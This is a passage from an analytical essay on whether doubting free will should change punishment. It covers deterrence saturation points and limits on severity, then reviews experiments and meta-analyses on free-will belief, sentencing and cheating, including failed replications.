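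Some critics think adopting responsibility skepticism is too risky. Ken Levy, in *Let's Not Do Responsibility Skepticism*, argues that it would worsen mass incarceration and lead to more innocent people being punished, the reverse of what Caruso predicts. Smilansky calls it a dangerous gamble. Nobody has tried it across a whole country, so both sides are partly guessing.

### When extra severity prevents nothing

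If preventing crime is the only reason to punish, the upper limit on justifiable severity is the saturation point, unless greater severity prevents crime in some way other than deterrence. This limit follows from the premise about prevention, and an experiment could not discover it.

Bentham reached much the same conclusion without using the idea of a saturation point. One of his rules was that a punishment should never be greater than his other rules required. He also thought a punishment should not tend to cause needless pain, and he called this property frugality. Pereboom draws a similar limit from self-defence. If the threat of a month in prison is enough to deter car theft, the state may not threaten two years.

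Frugality may require the state to stop well before the saturation point, and some populations have no saturation point. Suppose one person in ten ignores penalties, and each increase of 250 in severity halves the number of offenders among the rest. Certainty is 0.2, as before.

| Severity (s) | Share who offend | Average penalty per head of population | Extra punishment for each further offence prevented |
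|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 32.5% | 32.5 | – |
| 1,000 | 15.6% | 31.3 | none |
| 1,500 | 11.4% | 34.2 | 70 |
| 2,000 | 10.4% | 41.4 | 682 |

If an offence harms its victim by 100, raising severity from 1,000 to 1,500 prevents about as much suffering as it adds. Raising it from 1,500 to 2,000 still deters a few people, but it adds nearly seven times as much suffering as it prevents. Someone who thinks offenders' suffering counts as much as anyone else's should therefore stop at 1,500.

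Real legislators don't have a table like this. The studies of real penalties haven't located a saturation point for any crime, and that point would move if the police changed their methods. In the population with gains from 0 to 100, raising the certainty of punishment from 0.2 to 0.5 would lower the saturation point from 500 to 200. If a state could reasonably catch more offenders, it can't show that a long sentence is necessary just by pointing out that it catches very few.

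Shaw's demand for strong justification still applies when nobody knows whether the twentieth year of a sentence deters anyone, because the year is certainly a severe harm. The mere possibility of deterring somebody seems too weak a reason to impose it, although a small chance of preventing something terrible can be reason enough. In Shaw's example, pressing a button has a 10% chance of destroying the world, and the state would plainly be entitled to stop people pressing it. Uncertainty about deterrence therefore counts more heavily against long sentences for burglary than against long sentences for planning a massacre.

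### Other reasons for severity

Incapacitation may be a reason for a longer sentence even when the extra time deters nobody else. A man who would kill again if released, for example, may have to stay in prison much longer than deterrence requires. But this argument supports detaining him only while he is dangerous, and it gives no reason to make his cell unpleasant.

A retributivist can go further and justify keeping a harmless 75-year-old murderer in prison because he deserves it. The argument from prevention can't refute this, since it starts from a premise that retributivists reject. But it does mean that retributivists shouldn't call his last years in prison deterrence unless those years deter somebody.

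Retributivists may also want less severity than deterrence requires. Deterring the bicycle thief required a penalty of more than 5,000, fifty times his gain. A retributivist can say that nobody deserves that for stealing a bicycle, but a sceptic who cares only about prevention might have to recommend it. Caruso thinks proportionality is too vague to offer much protection. Sentences for the same crime vary widely between countries, and an American court gave Terry Nichols, an accomplice in the Oklahoma City bombing, 161 life sentences. The criticism is fair, but even a vague limit can rule out a penalty of 5,000 for stealing a bicycle.

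Sceptics therefore need a limit that depends on neither desert nor deterrence. Pereboom proposes that punishment must leave the offender able to live a reasonably flourishing life. Vilhauer thinks that nobody could deserve the most painful punishment possible, even if we had free will, so it must be wrong for some other reason. His choosers would refuse it because they might have to endure it.

The harshest punishment that such a limit allows may be too mild to deter bicycle theft. If the state can't compensate by catching more thieves, it will have to make bicycles harder to steal or accept that some will be stolen.

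## Does doubting free will change how people punish and behave?

If reading that nobody has free will made people steal more, that would be a reason to worry about publishing the idea, but it wouldn't make the idea any less true. Vohs and Schooler (2008) accepted this in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, where they reported that such reading makes people cheat. They thought free will might be an illusion that still helps people to behave well. Smilansky fears that losing the illusion would be disastrous, while Caruso expects people to give up retribution and be better for it. Both predictions are about psychology, so experiments can partly test them.

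### Do people punish for desert or for deterrence?

Most people seem to base punishments on what the offender deserves rather than on deterrence. In *Why Do We Punish?*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) found that the punishments 336 people chose depended heavily on how serious and immoral the offence was, but little on how common it was or how likely the police were to detect it. Someone choosing a sentence to deter crime should care how often the crime goes unpunished, since that affects the expected penalty. In a later study with 351 people, most said they strongly favoured deterrence, but their own sentences seemed to follow desert alone.

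This needn't be hypocrisy. Rawls thought that a judge should look at what the defendant did and leave deterrence to the legislator. Someone might want laws that deter and still think it unfair to give one thief a longer sentence because other thieves got away. But people are also inconsistent about the laws themselves. *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) found in two studies with nationally representative samples that people supported laws designed for deterrence in the abstract but rejected the consequences of those laws.

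Incapacitation doesn't explain the sentences most people choose either. In the experiments in *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), people gave longer sentences for more serious crimes, but not to offenders who were more likely to reoffend. The exception was a man whose violence came from a brain tumour. People wanted to lock him up to prevent further harm rather than to give him what he deserved. So people can put desert aside when they have a mechanical explanation for one man's crime, but a mechanical explanation of everybody's behaviour might not have the same effect.

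### Milder sentences for a killer

Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014) began *Free Will and Punishment* with a survey of 244 Americans. People who believed more strongly in free will also supported retribution more. Someone whose belief was one standard deviation above average tended to be 0.24 standard deviations above average in support for retribution (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). This fell to 0.16 after allowing for age, religion, politics and other differences. Belief in free will had no clear relationship with support for punishment that benefits society.

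In the first experiment, 46 students read a passage from a book by the biologist Francis Crick. Half read one that rejects free will, and the other half read one on a different subject. They then acted as jurors in the case of a man who had beaten someone to death. He would first have two years of treatment that was almost certain to stop him offending again, and both sides in court agreed that keeping him locked up after that would deter nobody else. Any further imprisonment would therefore be retribution. On a scale from 1 (treatment only) to 7 (life without parole), students who had read the attack on free will chose 2.91 on average, compared with 3.96 for the others, a large difference (0.82 standard deviations).

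Shariff and colleagues describe this as roughly five years in prison instead of ten. The figures are approximate because the steps on the scale are unequal. Moving from 2 to 3 adds three years, while moving from 4 to 5 adds fifteen, though with a chance of parole.

In the next experiment, 88 students read magazine-style articles about either brain research or topics such as nuclear power. The brain articles never mentioned free will, but their readers still chose milder sentences (3.10 against 3.83, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations) and blamed the killer less.

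The researchers also questioned students at the start and end of a ten-week course. Average sentences fell from 3.41 to 2.91 among neuroscience students and from 3.32 to 3.08 among geography students. Only the neuroscience students' drop was statistically significant, but the difference between the two drops could easily have been due to chance. The neuroscience students who felt they had learned most about the brain became the most lenient, but their grades didn't predict any change. These results are weak evidence that the neuroscience course made students more lenient.

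Since the story ruled out deterrence, these experiments can't show whether people who doubt free will would choose milder sentences when prison does deter. Only the survey addresses that question, and its respondents said what they thought punishment was for. Carlsmith's work suggests their answers are a poor guide to the sentences they would choose.

### Judges, and 145 experiments

In *Professional judges' disbelief in free will does not decrease punishment*, Genschow, Rigoni and colleagues gave Crick's passages to 87 judges in Germany, who then recommended sentences for ten crimes, including a contract killing and a stabbing. Judges who had read the attack on free will recommended 110 months on average, and the others recommended 115. Chance could easily explain a gap that small, but with so few judges, the data are also consistent with a real reduction of a year and a half.

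The paper's title slightly overstates its findings. The judges' overall belief score fell by about half a standard deviation, but most of that change came from questions about whether the mind is more than the brain. Their answers to the questions about free will itself hardly changed. The judges also averaged less than three years' experience in criminal law, compared with sixteen in private law.

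The judges rated how much they had thought about each aim of punishment. Those who had read the attack on free will said they focused more on retribution than on deterrence, the opposite of what a sceptic would hope for. Across all the judges, those who focused more on retribution gave longer sentences, but a focus on deterrence made no clear difference. This fits Carlsmith's finding about ordinary people.

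*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The table gives the average effects of messages against free will, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 |
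| Belief in determinism | 53 | +0.17 | +0.09 to +0.24 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to +0.07 |
| Cheating | 8 | +0.39 | −0.12 to +0.91 |
| Antisocial behaviour, including cheating | 23 | +0.33 | +0.11 to +0.55 |

The messages change what people say about free will, but not by much. The effects on conduct and punishment came mostly from small experiments, while larger ones tended to find nothing. This pattern often appears when researchers publish small studies only if the results are striking. When Genschow, Cracco and colleagues corrected for such selective publication, all three effects on conduct and punishment fell to zero, though they warn that the correction is unreliable for outcomes with so few experiments.

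A rough calculation shows how hard it would be to detect an effect on punishment. Suppose that the relationship in the American survey is entirely causal, so that losing one standard deviation of belief in free will lowers support for retribution by 0.24. A message that lowers belief by 0.29 should then lower support for retribution by

0.24 × 0.29 ≈ 0.07

standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, an experiment would need about 6,400 people. The experiments in the meta-analysis averaged fewer than 100 in each group. By the same reasoning, an effect of 0.82, like the one in the experiment with 46 students, would require belief to fall by more than three standard deviations. That result was therefore probably a large overestimate, but the later failures don't rule out a small effect.

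### Why do believers punish more?

The link between belief in free will and harsher attitudes is much easier to find in surveys than in experiments. Genschow and colleagues mention an analysis of survey data from 46 countries in which belief in free will predicted support for punishing criminals. More recently, *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* reported a similar link and attributed it to believers holding offenders more responsible.

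Such surveys can't show that doubt would make people lenient. Wanting to punish someone may strengthen the belief that the person acted freely. Differences between countries can also make the results misleading. *Exploring Free Will Beliefs and Attitudes Towards Punishment* examined Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. According to *Meditation, free-will beliefs, and sentencing attitudes*, a pilot study in India, people in the combined sample from those three countries who believed more strongly in free will favoured harsher punishment, but both belief and harshness also varied by country. If one country had more believers and, for unrelated reasons, a stricter tradition of punishment, the combined figures would show a link even if there were none within any of the three.

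### Does doubt make people cheat?

In Vohs and Schooler's first experiment, 30 students read one of Crick's passages and then did twenty arithmetic problems on a computer. The experimenters told them that a fault would make the answer to each problem appear unless they pressed the space bar. Students who had read the attack on free will let the answers appear more often, by 0.88 standard deviations. In the second experiment, Vohs and Schooler split 122 students into five groups. Some of them could mark their own tests and pay themselves a dollar for each correct answer, and no one could check. Those who had first read fifteen statements in favour of determinism took more money than any other group.

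Other researchers haven't been able to reproduce these results. *Many Labs 5* repeated the first experiment with 621 people. The passage didn't change their belief in free will, and the difference in cheating was 0.08 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.22. That interval rules out anything close to the original effect.

Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues ran five studies for *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, three of which gave people a chance to cheat. In the largest, 982 people worked through fifteen problems on paper and reported their own scores, and the ten highest scorers received a bonus. The statements lowered belief in free will by about 0.15 standard deviations. But people who had read them claimed 9.9 correct answers on average, slightly fewer than the 10.1 the others claimed. Vohs and Schooler have since acknowledged that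 the link is more elusive than they thought, and Schooler co-wrote the meta-analysis.

Even if the original results had held up, they would have been about conscience rather than deterrence. The participants believed that nobody could catch them, so no penalty could have influenced them. To find out whether people who doubt free will respond less to threats, researchers would need an experiment in which participants could be caught and punished.

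### What would widespread doubt do to deterrence?

A thief who stops believing in free will still dislikes prison, so the expected penalty should deter him as much as before. But he might become fatalistic and decide that nothing he does makes any difference. In thirteen of the experiments that Genschow, Cracco and colleagues collected, messages against free will raised belief in fate by a small amount, 0.13 standard deviations on average, but answers to a questionnaire about fate don't show how people would behave when they risk being caught.

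Doubt could also weaken guilt. In the earlier population with gains from 0 to 100, 50% offended when guilt was worth 30, severity was 100 and certainty was 0.2. If doubt reduced guilt to 20, 60% would offend, and severity would have to rise to 150 to return the share to 50%. A society that doubted free will might then need harsher penalties than one that believed in it. The failed replications give little reason to expect this, but they don't exclude it.

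Doubting free will might change the people who set penalties more than the people who face them. If most of us choose sentences by what offenders deserve, a general loss of belief in desert would remove our main guide. Sentences might become milder, and crime would rise little where the extra years were deterring hardly anyone. But preventing crime can also be a reason for long detention, as it was for the man with the tumour.

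Explanations of a particular crime seem to affect blame and punishment more than general theories about free will do. Monroe, Brady and Malle found that people's moral judgements depended on whether they believed a particular person had a choice, and not on their general beliefs about free will. Shariff and colleagues cite a study in which judges gave a hypothetical psychopath a shorter sentence when the description included a biological cause.

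Most of these experiments tested the effect of a few minutes' reading, so the results may not apply to a society that had doubted free will for decades. Messages against free will lowered belief by 0.38 standard deviations when researchers measured it immediately, but by only 0.21 when people did another task first. Genschow, Cracco and colleagues suggest that people whose beliefs shift easily may hold them weakly, and that weak beliefs have little influence on conduct. People may also object to cheating for reasons unrelated to free will. Repeated exposure could have a stronger effect, but the ten-week neuroscience course is the closest any of these studies came to testing that.

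Genschow and colleagues think doubt about free will may have left the German judges' sentences unchanged because the judges relied on legal rules and earlier published sentences. A judge who stops believing in free will must still apply the same statutes, so doubt would probably have to change the law before it changed many sentences.
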